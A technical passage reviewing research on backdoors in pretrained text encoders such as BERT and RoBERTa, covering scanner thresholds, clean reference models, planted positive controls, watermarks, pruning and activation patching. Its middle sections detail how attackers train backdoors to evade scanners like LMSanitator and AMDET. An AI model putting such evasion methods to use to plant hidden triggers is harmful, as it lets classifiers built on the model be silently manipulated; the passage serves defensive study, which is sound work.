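An alarm that is probably false can still be a good reason to reject a checkpoint. If 1.5% of alarms are correct, rejecting every flagged checkpoint is worthwhile when a missed backdoor would do at least 66 times as much harm as replacing a clean checkpoint. If 13% are correct, the harm need only be 6.5 times as great. Someone choosing among several equivalent copies of BERT might reasonably reject one on the first alarm, but someone with the only encoder for a rare language should investigate further.

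The same reasoning determines where to put the threshold. Loosening it catches more backdoors and flags more clean models, and is worthwhile as long as

*p* × (extra detection rate) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (extra false positive rate) × (cost of a false alarm).

Many researchers instead choose the threshold with the best F1, which depends on the proportion of models in the test that have backdoors. Wang and colleagues did this for AMDET, their scanner for the text encoders of image-and-text models. AMDET flags a model only if a large enough share of the loss surface around the recovered vector curves upwards. Lowering the required share from 90% to 80% improved F1, and the published rates are consistent with about 11 more backdoors caught for 10 more false alarms. But if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the same change would cause roughly 450 to 900 more false alarms for each additional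 backdoor caught, depending on how many clean models the test included.

AMDET's other thresholds were easier to set. Requiring 99% of prompts, rather than 80%, to show high similarity among tokens increased precision from 70% to 76% and left recall at 97%. Changes that reduce one kind of error without increasing the other are worth looking for before trading one for the other.

It also matters whether researchers set the threshold before or after seeing the results. *CLIBE* uses a fixed threshold of 2.0, derived from a normal distribution, but gives each competing scanner the threshold with the best F1 on the test models that flags at most 10% of the clean ones. This favours the competitors, because their thresholds are tuned on a labelled test set, which a user with a single suspect checkpoint doesn't have.

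A user who has a collection of clean models similar to the suspect can avoid this problem by scanning them and the suspect with the same settings, including the number of restarts. The user then raises an alarm only if the suspect's score is more extreme than every clean model's. With 25 clean models, a clean suspect from the same source has a 1/26 chance, or 3.8%, of getting the most extreme score and causing a false positive. A false positive rate of 0.1% would take 999 clean models.

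### Clean test models that are too much alike

The published false positive rates come from large but uniform collections of models. For each of four public encoders, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned 120 clean copies and drew 30 of them for each attack, so the 480 clean tests may include some models more than once. Wang and colleagues had 1,800 clean models from three encoder families, all fine-tuned on the same set of image captions.

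Fine-tuning leaves much of an encoder unchanged, so fine-tuned copies of the same encoder probably share many of its quirks. If the original encoder has a direction that resembles a backdoor, a scanner may flag many of the copies; otherwise it may flag none. LMSanitator's false positive rates for the four encoders were 0%, 6.7%, 6.7% and 10.8%.

Treating the 480 models as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 8.5% for the average rate. But a user with a different encoder needs to predict the rate for that encoder, and a standard prediction interval based on the four encoders' rates runs from 0% to 22%. This interval is crude, because four encoders are a small and non-random sample, but it reflects the uncertainty more realistically.

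The clean models also differ from the raw checkpoint the user wants to scan, which hasn't been trained as a classifier. That training tends to pull the [CLS] vectors of each class together, so an inserted vector that pushes every sentence into one class might make the outputs look collapsed. This could be why most of LMSanitator's false alarms came from [CLS], and a raw checkpoint might cause fewer of them.

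A better clean set would include models trained with the attacker's full procedure, on the same text and for the same number of steps, but without triggers. Otherwise, a scanner could partly be detecting the extra training instead of the backdoor.

### MultiBERTs as a clean set

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a better collection for BERT, made by pretraining BERT-base 25 times from different random weights and with the training data in different orders. The collection was meant to help researchers distinguish the properties of one checkpoint from those of the training procedure, which is also the problem here. On most tasks, the original BERT's scores fall within the range of the 25 models.

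Nobody seems to have tested a backdoor scanner on the MultiBERTs. Pretraining each one took four and a half days on 16 TPU chips, but anyone can download them. LMSanitator takes seven minutes per BERT-base model, so it could scan all 25 in about three hours. Its settings might need adjusting, because Wei and colleagues tuned it on cased BERT models and the MultiBERTs are uncased.

Even if a scanner flagged none of the 25 models, its true false positive rate on such models could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. There are also 140 checkpoints from partway through training, but they come from only five of the runs, so they add much less evidence than 140 independent models would. They could still show whether a scanner wrongly flags models whose training is unfinished.

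All the MultiBERTs have the same architecture and were trained on the same books and Wikipedia text, so a user can learn little from them about RoBERTa or a biomedical encoder. To judge a biomedical BERT, a user could continue pretraining several MultiBERTs on public medical papers. This would produce clean biomedical models that started from different weights.

Small sets of clean models are a problem for newer scanners too. Patronus, by Zhao and colleagues, raised no false alarms on 15 clean models, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 18%.

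### Testing the scanner on a known backdoor

A scan that finds nothing may mean that the checkpoint is clean or that the search failed. To help tell which, the user can run a positive control by planting a backdoor in a copy of a model with the suspect checkpoint's architecture and checking whether the scanner finds it. The planted backdoor is harmless as long as the user keeps the copy private and deletes it afterwards.

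The POR attack by Shen and colleagues is suitable for this control because its loss is simple and it keeps the copy's outputs on clean inputs close to the original's. The user picks a trigger and a target vector, trains the copy, and confirms that the trigger makes the outputs of unrelated sentences converge. The scan should then run with the same settings intended for the suspect. To pass the control, the scanner should both raise an alarm and recover a vector that matches the planted one, since an alarm without a match could come from an unrelated quirk.

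A single control gives little information about the miss rate. Even if the scanner finds all ten planted backdoors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The controls should also differ in the kind of trigger, the output it acts on and the number of triggers, because LMSanitator's miss rate depended heavily on the attack.

If the suspect has an unusual architecture and no clean version exists, the user can plant the control in a copy of the suspect. The copy may already contain someone else's backdoor, so it can't serve as a clean model, but the user can still test whether the search recovers the vector they planted. If it does, and the same search finds nothing in the untouched suspect, the negative result is more convincing.

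The backdoored BERT models released with NeuBA and POR can serve as ready-made controls. They are useful for checking that the software works, but a scanner's developers may already have tuned it on them.

A researcher could run a more systematic test by planting a backdoor in each of the 25 MultiBERTs and comparing each backdoored model with its own clean version. Sellam and colleagues recommend such paired designs for measuring the effect of a change to a model, because the two versions share starting weights.

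### Weakly and strongly trained backdoors

Positive controls can be misleading if the user trains them more or less thoroughly than an attacker would. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) studied this effect by planting backdoors in fine-tuned classifiers under three training settings. The backdoors made the classifiers choose a fixed label.

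| Training | Share of texts poisoned | Learning rate | Training stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | when the attack succeeded 70% of the time |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | when the attack succeeded 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes over the data |

The main experiment used RoBERTa-base, two datasets (movie reviews and hate speech) and three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual grammatical structure). It tested three detectors, giving 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. PICCOLO and DBS search for trigger words, while the third detector, a meta-classifier, learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights.

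All three detectors did fairly well on a standard benchmark. In the 2024 version of the paper, Yan and colleagues report that PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and the other two caught 69% each. The detectors correctly cleared 83% to 100% of the clean models. But in the main experiment, both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations. In one case on the hate speech data, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Three other models, including Llama 3.2 1B, showed a similar trend.

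Conservative and aggressive training seem to hide the backdoor in different ways. With conservative training, gradients still led towards the trigger, but in one case the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A search could therefore find the trigger and then reject it because the loss was too high. With aggressive training, the loss was nearly flat in a wide area around the trigger, so the search had little gradient to follow. Aggressive training also moved the weights far from those of the models the meta-classifier was trained on.

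*CLIBE* reports a milder effect for another kind of detector. Reducing the poisoned share from 10% to 1% lowered detection from at least 90% to 80%, and also lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 85%.

None of these experiments used a raw encoder with a planted target vector, but a similar problem seems likely with one. LMSanitator's diversity filter rejects a candidate if the outputs vary across sentences by more than about 0.2 in a typical coordinate. With a weakly trained backdoor, the outputs might vary by 0.3 and still control the label, because a head usually tolerates small errors in the target vector. Wei and colleagues wouldn't have seen such cases, since they discarded models in which the attack's training hadn't fully converged. The positive controls should therefore include some weakly trained backdoors, to show at what strength the scanner stops finding them.

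### Watermarks that look like backdoors

Some developers build secret triggers into their own models. If someone copies one of these models and sells access to it, the developer can send it texts containing the trigger and use the odd answers as proof of ownership.

Li, Cheng and colleagues describe such a watermark for BERT and RoBERTa in *PLMmark* (2023). The owner signs a message with a private key, hashes the signature and divides the hash by the vocabulary size. The remainder is the position of the first trigger token in the vocabulary. Hashing the result again gives the next trigger, and so on for up to six triggers.

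The owner then trains the encoder much as in the UOR attack, with a contrastive loss that gathers the outputs for each trigger into a separate cluster. After fine-tuning on movie reviews, the BERT watermark worked 99.6% of the time. Li and colleagues use NeuBA and POR as competing watermarks in their experiments.

A scan for collapsed outputs should therefore flag a model with this watermark, although nobody seems to have tested it. The flag would be a false alarm only in the sense that the owner didn't intend an attack. The trigger still overrides the rest of the text, so anyone who learns it can manipulate classifiers built on the model.

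Other watermarks would affect different scans. *VertMark* (Cheng, Kong et al., 2026) proposes a watermark for medical, financial and legal models that requires no training. The owner replaces a rare token's embedding with a slightly altered copy of a common field-specific word's embedding, so the model treats the two almost as synonyms. Sentences containing the rare token keep their different meanings, so their outputs shouldn't collapse. But a search for rare tokens whose embeddings are unusually similar to those of common words, which might reveal some RIPPLe backdoors, would probably flag this watermark too. Users are also least likely to have a clean version for comparison when the model is specialised.

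A user who suspects a watermark can ask the publisher to explain it. With PLMmark, the publisher can provide the message, the signature and the public key. The user can then check the signature, recompute the six triggers and compare them with those the scan found. A valid signature shows who chose the six triggers, but an attacker can sign a message too, and the signature doesn't explain any other triggers the scan found.

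## How scanners fare against an attacker who knows them

Most published detection rates come from backdoors that nobody tried to hide. But the scanners are public, so an attacker can read how one works and train a backdoor that weakens the signal it measures. LMSanitator searches for the attacker's target vector, and AMDET searches for an inserted vector that makes a text's tokens alike. The papers introducing them each test such an attack on their own scanner. The important results are how far detection falls and how much the attacker has to give up to lower it.

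Wei and colleagues ran four such tests on LMSanitator, with 30 backdoored models in each setting.

### Planting fewer vectors

LMSanitator succeeds more often when there are several vectors to find, so an attacker can make its search harder by planting only one or two. The table shows the share of models that LMSanitator detected when the attacker did this.

| Encoder | One vector, word trigger | One vector, phrase trigger | Two vectors, word triggers | Two vectors, phrase triggers |
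| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 77% | 80% | 83% | 93% |
| RoBERTa-base | 97% | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| BERT-large | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT-base | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only RoBERTa-large shows a clear drop, from 93% with six POR vectors. With 30 models, a measured rate of 77% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 90%.

An attacker who uses fewer vectors has fewer chances of getting the label he needs. If each vector falls under one of four labels at random, a particular label is available with probability 0.25 for one vector, 0.44 for two and 0.82 for six. Multiplying these probabilities by the share of RoBERTa-large models that LMSanitator missed (with word triggers, for one and two vectors) gives the attacker's chance of having both an undetected model and the right label. That chance is about 6% with one vector, 7% with two and 5% with six, so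 he gains almost nothing by using fewer. In a two-label task such as spam filtering, he does gain, because the same calculation gives about 12% for one or two vectors and 7% for six.

The user can win most of it back by running 60 restarts instead of 30.

### Common words as triggers

LMSanitator compares a sentence's output with and without the inserted vectors. If the defender's supposedly clean sentences already contain the trigger, their outputs are already at the target vector, so the search can't move them there. Wei and colleagues therefore assumed an attacker who knows the word frequencies in the defender's text, and chose triggers from three frequency bands.

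Using common words as triggers didn't help the attacker evade LMSanitator. On RoBERTa-large, it detected 77% of models with rare triggers and 93% of those with moderately common or common ones. On the other three encoders, it detected at least 97% regardless of how common the triggers were. The researchers suspect that rare triggers are harder to find because rare words lie at the edge of the embedding space, further from the search's starting points.

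I wouldn't expect this test to put much pressure on the scanner, though.

 

The common band starts at one occurrence per 1,000 words. A word at that frequency appears in only about 2% of 20-word sentences, so the search is free to move the other 98%. The researchers also had to combine words from this band into phrases, which are rarer still, because the attack didn't converge on very common words alone. That failure is probably the attacker's main obstacle, because an encoder that returned the target vector for most ordinary sentences would be useless.

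### Spreading the triggered outputs apart

LMSanitator rejects a candidate vector if the outputs for different sentences don't converge. To exploit this, Wei and colleagues trained backdoors with an extra training term that rewards different outputs for different triggered texts. They planted these backdoors in RoBERTa-base and built prompt-tuned classifiers that sort news into four topics.

A text counts as an error in the table if any trigger makes the classifier mislabel it. "Control" is the share of texts that, with a trigger added, get the label the classifier assigns to that trigger alone. Pressure levels aren't comparable between POR and BToP.

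| Attack | Pressure to spread | Clean accuracy | Errors | Control | Models detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POR | lowest | 92% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| | low | 90% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| | middle | 89% | 78% | 38% | 50% |
| | high | 88% | 41% | 18% | 3% |
| | highest | 85% | 21% | 10% | 0% |
| BToP | lowest | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | low | 87% | 99% | 91% | 93% |
| | middle | 87% | 86% | 52% | 63% |
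| | high | 85% | 32% | 14% | 0% |
| | highest | 82% | 17% | 9% | 0% |

The attacker can escape detection completely, but the triggers then seldom produce the intended label and clean accuracy drops by up to seven points.

The middle rows are less reassuring because they show that undetected models can still get most triggered texts wrong. Each row is an average over 30 models, and LMSanitator missed 15 of the POR models. Even if the 15 detected models got every triggered text wrong, the missed ones must have averaged at least 56% errors for the overall figure to reach 78%. The same calculation for BToP gives at least 62%. The averages don't set a minimum for control, which may have been almost zero in the missed models.

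Control over which label a trigger produces also matters less when there are only two labels. Any error on a spam message lets it through, so an attacker who can only cause errors may have all he needs. Assigning labels at random would misclassify three in four news texts if there are four topics. It would let a spam message through only half the time, but the spammer can send it again with another trigger.

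### Keeping triggered outputs close to clean ones

LMSanitator also requires the inserted vectors to move the output a long way. In the fourth test, which again used RoBERTa-base, Wei and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between triggered and clean outputs.

| Attack | Pressure to stay close | Errors | Control | Models detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POR | 1 (lowest) | 100% | 99% | 100% |
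| | 2 | 98% | 91% | 97% |
| | 3 | 83% | 54% | 87% |
| | 4 | 40% | 28% | 60% |
| | 5 | 27% | 11% | 40% |
| | 6 (highest) | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| BToP | 1 (lowest) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 2 | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| | 3 | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| | 4 (highest) | 84% | 61% | 77% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. For POR, this was a worse trade-off than spreading the outputs, because LMSanitator still detected 40% of the models even with control down to 11%. BToP did better. LMSanitator missed three of the 30 BToP models at the second pressure level. Control across all 30 averaged 99%, so it must have averaged at least 85% in those three. Three misses could be chance, but they show that a model can escape a scan with its backdoor almost intact.

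Some conflict between the two goals is unavoidable. If a trigger sends every text to the same vector *v* but moves no output by more than ε, then any two clean outputs *a* and *b* satisfy

‖*a* − *b*‖ ≤ ‖*a* − *v*‖ + ‖*v* − *b*‖ ≤ 2ε.

A useful encoder has to give different texts different outputs, so ε can't be very small. But ε can be smaller than in these tests, because POR's hand-written vector of 1s and −1s starts far from all clean outputs. BadCSE takes its target from a real sentence, so the target already lies among the clean outputs. Nobody seems to have tested LMSanitator on BadCSE, so the trade-off measured for POR may not apply to it.

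### Does control require agreement?

These results suggest that evading LMSanitator by hiding the agreement among triggered outputs weakens the attack. An attacker needs that agreement to make a classifier he has never seen give one label to texts of every kind.

But the head can give two outputs the same label even when they are far apart. In the earlier four-number example, the spam filter's "not spam" row minus its "spam" row was (−2, −2, 1, 0). The outputs (−1, −1, 1, 5) and (−1, −1, 1, −5) both score 5 points higher for "not spam" than for "spam", because the fourth number is multiplied by zero. If another user's head had the difference (−2, −2, 1, 2), the first output would score 15 points higher for "not spam" and the second 5 points lower, so the two texts would get different labels.

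The trade-off depends on how much the attacker knows about the head. An attacker who knows nothing about it has to keep the outputs similar in most directions that a head might use. If the attacker can guess the task, as in RIPPLe, much less similarity may be enough. Even if the attacker can't guess the task, a head that sums hundreds of coordinates can tolerate differences in some of them.

The extra term in the spreading test rewards differences in every coordinate, including those that the head relies on, so the test doesn't measure how much disagreement an attack can tolerate in this way. A more selective attack might keep more control for the same drop in detection. The figures above are therefore evidence that evasion reduces the attacker's control, but they don't establish the smallest possible reduction.

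A defender could respond by measuring agreement between a head's predictions instead of between the encoder's outputs. The defender would train several small heads for different tasks on the frozen encoder, insert a candidate vector into unrelated texts, and check whether each head gives nearly all of them the same label. This would catch outputs that differ only in ways the heads ignore. Clean models would need the same test for comparison, since an unusual input can also push an ordinary classifier towards one label. Nobody seems to have tried this as a scanner.

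### AMDET and the limits of a developer's own test

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET against an attacker who knows that it relies on similarity among tokens. They added a penalty on that similarity to the backdoor's training and trained 75 models at each of three settings.

| Penalty | Attack success rate | Recall | Similarity of recovered and real trigger outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 97.45% | 0.890 |
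| Weaker | 99% | 96.00% | 0.875 |
| Stronger | 97.5% | 97.14% | 0.873 |

Recall and the attack's success barely changed. (Two of the recall figures don't correspond to a whole number of models out of 75, but the differences are too small to matter.) Wang and colleagues conclude that AMDET is robust, but they don't report whether the penalty made the tokens of triggered texts less alike. If it did, the search must have found inserted vectors that still made the tokens alike, which would be a much stronger result. But the published figures would also fit a penalty that failed and left the scanner's signal intact.

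The test also covers only one of the properties that AMDET uses. It doesn't check whether an attacker could evade the comparison with a reference model, without which AMDET found no backdoors, or the curvature test that separates planted backdoors from natural ones.

Tests in which developers choose the attack are weak evidence that a scanner is robust, because a developer can stop once the scanner has survived a reasonable attempt, while an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. LMSanitator's tests are more informative. In two of them, it strengthened the POR attack's evasion until detection reached zero and reported what the attacker lost as a result.

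Scanners can also perform worse when people other than their developers test them, even if nobody is trying to evade detection. Yan and colleagues greatly reduced some detectors' success on fine-tuned classifiers just by changing how intensively they trained the backdoors. Zhao and colleagues tested a modified version of LMSanitator that found only 42% of one set of word triggers after 25 rounds. Their changes may explain much of the shortfall, but users will probably still get worse results than a developer's best figures. Users who test a scanner by planting backdoors in private copies of a model could train some of those backdoors to resist the scanner and see at what point detection fails.

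Some backdoors fall outside these tests. A search over inserted words doesn't cover sentence-pattern triggers like those in *SynGhost*, by Cheng, Du and colleagues (2024), where the attacker rephrases a text to fit a chosen grammatical structure. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) showed in *Poison-then-Hide* that a backdoor in a vision encoder can stay dormant until a user fine-tunes the model for the kind of task the attacker expected, so a scan of the downloaded checkpoint may find nothing.

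## Finding and pruning the units that carry the backdoor

Someone who can't replace a flagged checkpoint may want to remove its backdoor by finding the neurons, attention heads or layers that carry it and disabling them without harming the model's normal performance. Most published methods choose these units using only clean text, because they assume that the user doesn't know the trigger. A user whose scan has recovered a target vector can also use that vector to choose them.

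### Neurons that are silent on clean text

Fine-pruning, a defense first developed for image classifiers, is based on the idea that neurons inactive on clean inputs may respond to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested it on BERT against their own attack, NeuBA. They fine-tuned the backdoored encoder on a task and measured how active each neuron was on clean text, in the attention and feed-forward parts of the layers. They then removed the least active neurons and fine-tuned the model again to restore its accuracy.

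They compared this with re-initialisation, which gives new random weights to part of the top of the model, and with attention distillation, which trains the classifier to match the attention patterns of a second model, the teacher. The table shows the attack success rate for each label, and the "clean score" rows show the model's score on clean text.

| Task and label | No defense | Re-initialisation | Attention distillation | Fine-pruning |
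| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2, positive | 100% | 58.0% | 100% | 8.7% |
| SST-2, negative | 93.0% | 7.2% | 99.7% | 12.5% |
| SST-2, clean score | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 92.0 |
| OLID, toxic | 99.9% | 26.6% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| OLID, not toxic | 91.9% | 75.9% | 62.6% | 44.6% |
| OLID, clean score | 80.7 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| Enron, spam | 99.2% | 26.7% | 100% | 2.1% |
| Enron, not spam | 92.5% | 1.9% | 98.6% | 2.0% |
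| Enron, clean score | 98.7 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.6 |

Fine-pruning worked best overall and reduced accuracy only slightly. Its weakest result was on OLID, where 44.6% of toxic posts still passed as harmless. Even a good model misclassifies some inputs, so pruning can't be expected to reduce the attack's success rate to zero. When Zhang and colleagues attacked clean BERT classifiers with ordinary tokens chosen to cause errors, 30.4% of toxic posts passed. The backdoor may therefore account for only about 14 of the 44.6 percentage points.

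Zhang and colleagues tried removing between 10% and 60% of the neurons and chose the percentage that gave the best resistance to NeuBA while preserving accuracy on each task. A user without the trigger can only measure accuracy, so they would probably get worse results.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the re-initialisation results that BERT's backdoor sits mainly in the top layers, but the evidence is thin. They got their best results by resetting only the pooler, a small layer between the [CLS] vector and the head, and did no better when they also reset the last transformer layer. A new pooler can't separate [CLS] vectors that are already identical. Since the reset worked fairly well on Enron, the triggered emails must still have had different vectors when they reached the pooler, which suggests that part of NeuBA's backdoor was in the old pooler.

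Attention distillation had no effect on SST-2 or Enron. In the original method, the teacher is the backdoored model after some fine-tuning on clean data. Distillation also uses only clean text, on which a backdoored model's attention looks normal, so it does little to remove the student's response to the trigger.

### How much pruning it takes

A user with several tasks may prefer to clean the encoder once, before fine-tuning. *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tested pruning at this stage on the original backdoored models released for the POR, BadPre and NeuBA attacks.

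They first counted the feed-forward neurons that fired at the [CLS] position only when the text contained a trigger. Across three tasks, they found 1,209 to 1,522 such neurons for POR and 1,555 to 2,065 for NeuBA, out of 36,864 in BERT-base. If the backdoor depended on these neurons alone, removing them, 3% to 6% of the total, would be enough to disable it.

Without the trigger, the user has to guess which neurons carry the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues removed the neurons with the lowest average activation on clean text and then fine-tuned the encoder on SST-2. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the triggers. "Heavy pruning" means removing half of the neurons for POR and BadPre and two thirds for NeuBA.

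| Backdoored model | No defense | All of the last layer's neurons removed | A third of all neurons removed | Heavy pruning | RECIPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POR, BERT | 99% | 99% | 67% | 33% | 12% |
| BadPre, BERT | 99% | 22% | 48% | 19% | 12% |
| NeuBA, BERT | 100% | 93% | 86% | 42% | 11% |
| NeuBA, RoBERTa | 99% | 99% | 89% | 35% | 9% |

Zhu and colleagues propose RECIPE, which continues pretraining on clean text while shrinking the feed-forward weights, so that training determines which weights remain. It lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 1 to 2 points, compared with 2 to 5 for heavy pruning.

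NeuBA and POR still worked after every feed-forward neuron in the last layer was removed, which is further evidence against a backdoor confined to the top of the encoder. Inactivity on clean text is also a poor guide to which neurons carry the backdoor. POR still worked two times out of three after pruning removed 12,288 neurons, a third of the total and over eight times the number that fired only for its trigger on SST-2. Part of the backdoor probably runs through neurons that are also active on clean text.

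Some neurons react to the trigger without controlling the output. On SST-2, RECIPE almost eliminated the NeuBA attack, although the model still had 1,535 trigger-only neurons, down from 2,065.

Testing a pruned encoder on one task doesn't show that it is safe for others. Heavy pruning cut the average attack success rate on BERT to about 5% for hate speech and news topics, far below the SST-2 figures. On RoBERTa, one NeuBA trigger still worked 98% of the time on news topics.

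Shen and colleagues had even less success when they pruned a classifier with their POR backdoor. Most triggers worked as well as before until 30% of the neurons were gone, and by then accuracy had fallen from 98.35% to 89.45%. At 50%, accuracy was 65%, but the triggers "serendipity" and "Descartes" still worked. They don't mention fine-tuning the model again after pruning. If they didn't, that may explain why accuracy fell so far.

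### How a trigger captures attention

Shen and colleagues attribute POR's success to attention. They inserted the trigger "uw" into "I love the movie" and compared attention in the clean and backdoored models. In the clean BERT, [CLS] attends mainly to itself in the first four layers and has no strong focus after that. In the backdoored BERT, [CLS] attends strongly to "u", the trigger's first token, in layers 7 to 12.

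[CLS] attends little to the second token, "##w". But "u" attends to "##w" in the first three layers, which fits the earlier finding that "u" alone never activates the backdoor. The model apparently combines the trigger's tokens in the lower layers and passes the result to [CLS] in the upper ones.

These maps combine all the attention heads in a layer. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines individual heads in backdoored BERT models and finds that the focus on triggers is clearest in the top 1% of heads, and only when the text contains a trigger. But a head that focuses on the trigger may not be what changes the output. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) warns that attention patterns can be misleading about causes, and disabling such heads had only limited benefit in the earlier experiment by Lyu and colleagues.

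Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, describe PURE, which tries to find such attention heads without knowing the trigger. For a text of *n* tokens, let *a*ⱼ be the share of its attention that [CLS] gives to token *j*. PURE calculates the variance

Var = Σⱼ (*a*ⱼ − 1/*n*)² / (*n* − 1),

which is 0 if [CLS] attends equally to every token and 1/*n* if it attends to only one. In a pilot experiment with 256 tokens, the maximum was 0.0039. One attention head in the last layer scored below 0.0005 on clean text and above 0.0035 on triggered text. PURE therefore treats attention heads with low variance on clean text as suspects, much as fine-pruning treats silent neurons.

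PURE fine-tunes the suspect model and removes the attention heads with the lowest variance, one at a time, until accuracy drops below 85%. It then removes the same heads from the original downloaded model and fine-tunes that model with a penalty on concentrated attention, based on √(Σ *a*ⱼ²). With four tokens, this value is 0.5 if each gets a quarter of the attention and 0.97 if one gets 97% and the others 1% each. The penalty is meant for heads that pruning misses, such as one that focuses on "bad" in a clean review but switches to the trigger when one is present.

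The table shows how often triggers made BERT classify negative SST-2 reviews as positive. Li and colleagues' layerwise attack trains the backdoor into every layer.

| Attack | Attacker's data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pruning only | Penalty only | Both (PURE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain poisoning | IMDb | 83% | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| RIPPLe | IMDb | 97% | 57% | 11% | 12% |
| Layerwise | IMDb | 98% | 21% | 84% | 15% |
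| Plain poisoning | SST-2 | 100% | 46% | 14% | 15% |
| RIPPLe | SST-2 | 100% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| Layerwise | SST-2 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 71% |

A clean model misclassifies about 8% of these reviews after ordinary fine-tuning and 10% after PURE, so several of the results are close to a clean model's error rate. PURE lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points in these tests and took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

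The penalty alone does about as well as the full method against plain poisoning and RIPPLe, so finding the right attention heads hardly matters for those attacks. Pruning matters for the layerwise attack, but PURE still fails in most cases if the attacker has the user's data. Zhao, Xu and Yuan tested PURE only on attacks aimed at a chosen label, though POR's effect on attention makes it plausible that PURE would also work against attacks that plant target vectors.

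### Strengthening the clean parts instead

Pruning for one task is a poor fit for a user who wants to share a frozen encoder among many. Kim and colleagues designed Obliviate for this case. The user trains only small additions to the encoder, such as adapters (extra layers), LoRA matrices (compact changes to existing weights) or prefixes (extra vectors at each layer). Obliviate minimises

*L*(task) − λ₁ Σ ‖*W*‖ + λ₂ Σ ‖*a*‖,

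where *W* stands for the weights of the additions and *a* for the attention that [CLS] pays in each attention head. The λ₁ term makes the clean additions larger, so that they count for more against the backdoored encoder. The λ₂ term discourages concentrated attention, like PURE's penalty. The user picks the largest λs that cost no more than 2% accuracy on clean text, which requires no knowledge of the trigger.

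On RoBERTa and SST-2, Kim and colleagues counted how often at least one of six triggers changed a correct answer, without and with Obliviate.

| Attack | Adapter | LoRA | Prefix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POR | 100% → 5% | 100% → 9% | 100% → 5% |
| NeuBA | 100% → 5% | 100% → 9% | 100% → 8% |
| BadPre | 51% → 3% | 51% → 5% | 51% → 4% |

Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.9 points. (BadPre's 51% fits the earlier suggestion that all its triggers produce the same label, because about half the reviews already have that label. On reviews with the other label, its best trigger worked every time.)

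Kim and colleagues also tried a version of POR that enlarges the encoder's weights and spreads attention more evenly over triggered text. Against Obliviate, this attack succeeded only 5% to 11% of the time. But Obliviate leaves the backdoor in the encoder, so the user has to apply Obliviate again for every new task. The λ₁ term also has no minimum, since larger weights always lower it, and too much training can damage the model.

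### Tracing a recovered vector through the network

A search such as LMSanitator returns a target vector *v* and the inserted vectors that produce it. A user can then test directly which units matter by using these vectors in activation patching. In the basic procedure, which *HydraHead* (2026) describes, the user runs the model on two nearly identical inputs, replaces one component's activation in one run with its activation from the other, and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

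For a flagged encoder, one input could be a clean sentence with the recovered vectors inserted, and the other the same sentence with an equal number of harmless tokens in their place, so that all positions match. Let *s* be the cosine similarity between the [CLS] output and *v*. The share of the backdoor's effect that depends on unit *u* is then

effect(*u*) = [ *s*(triggered) − *s*(triggered, *u* patched) ] / [ *s*(triggered) − *s*(harmless) ].

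Suppose *s* is 0.98 with the recovered vectors and 0.08 with the harmless tokens, a gap of 0.90. If patching one attention head lowers *s* from 0.98 to 0.53, the head's effect is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. The calculation requires no labels and no trained task head.

The user could start with whole layers, replacing the [CLS] vector after each one in turn. Replacing it early should have little effect, because later layers can still bring in the signal from the inserted positions. The effect should rise across the layers that carry the signal to [CLS], probably layers 7 to 12 for POR. The user can then rank the individual attention heads and neurons in those layers.

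Patching every attention head and feed-forward neuron in BERT-base individually would take 37,008 passes per sentence. Attribution patching, which *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses to rank attention heads, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a unit's activation is *a* in the triggered run and *a*₀ in the harmless run, patching it changes *s* by approximately (*a*₀ − *a*) · ∇*s*. With *a* = (1.2, 0.5), *a*₀ = (0.2, 1.0) and a gradient of (0.6, 0.2), the estimate is −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5. This is a linear approximation, so the user should confirm the top-ranked units by patching them.

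Ranking units one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out that every component of a transformer has a bypass, because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. If either of two attention heads can carry the trigger's signal alone, patching only one changes nothing, but patching both removes the backdoor. It therefore helps to patch groups of units as well.

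After disabling the highest-ranked units, the user would check that the recovered vectors no longer produce *v* and that outputs on clean inputs are still normal. The user should then scan again, because other planted vectors may depend on other units.

Researchers have tested only parts of this procedure on text encoders. Zhu and colleagues compared neurons on inputs with and without known triggers. Kim and colleagues measured how close each layer's output was to the attacker's vector and found that the upper layers came closest. But nobody seems to have patched a raw BERT or RoBERTa checkpoint with recovered vectors, or pruned one using the resulting ranking. The recovered vectors might activate different units from the real trigger, since they needn't match any token.

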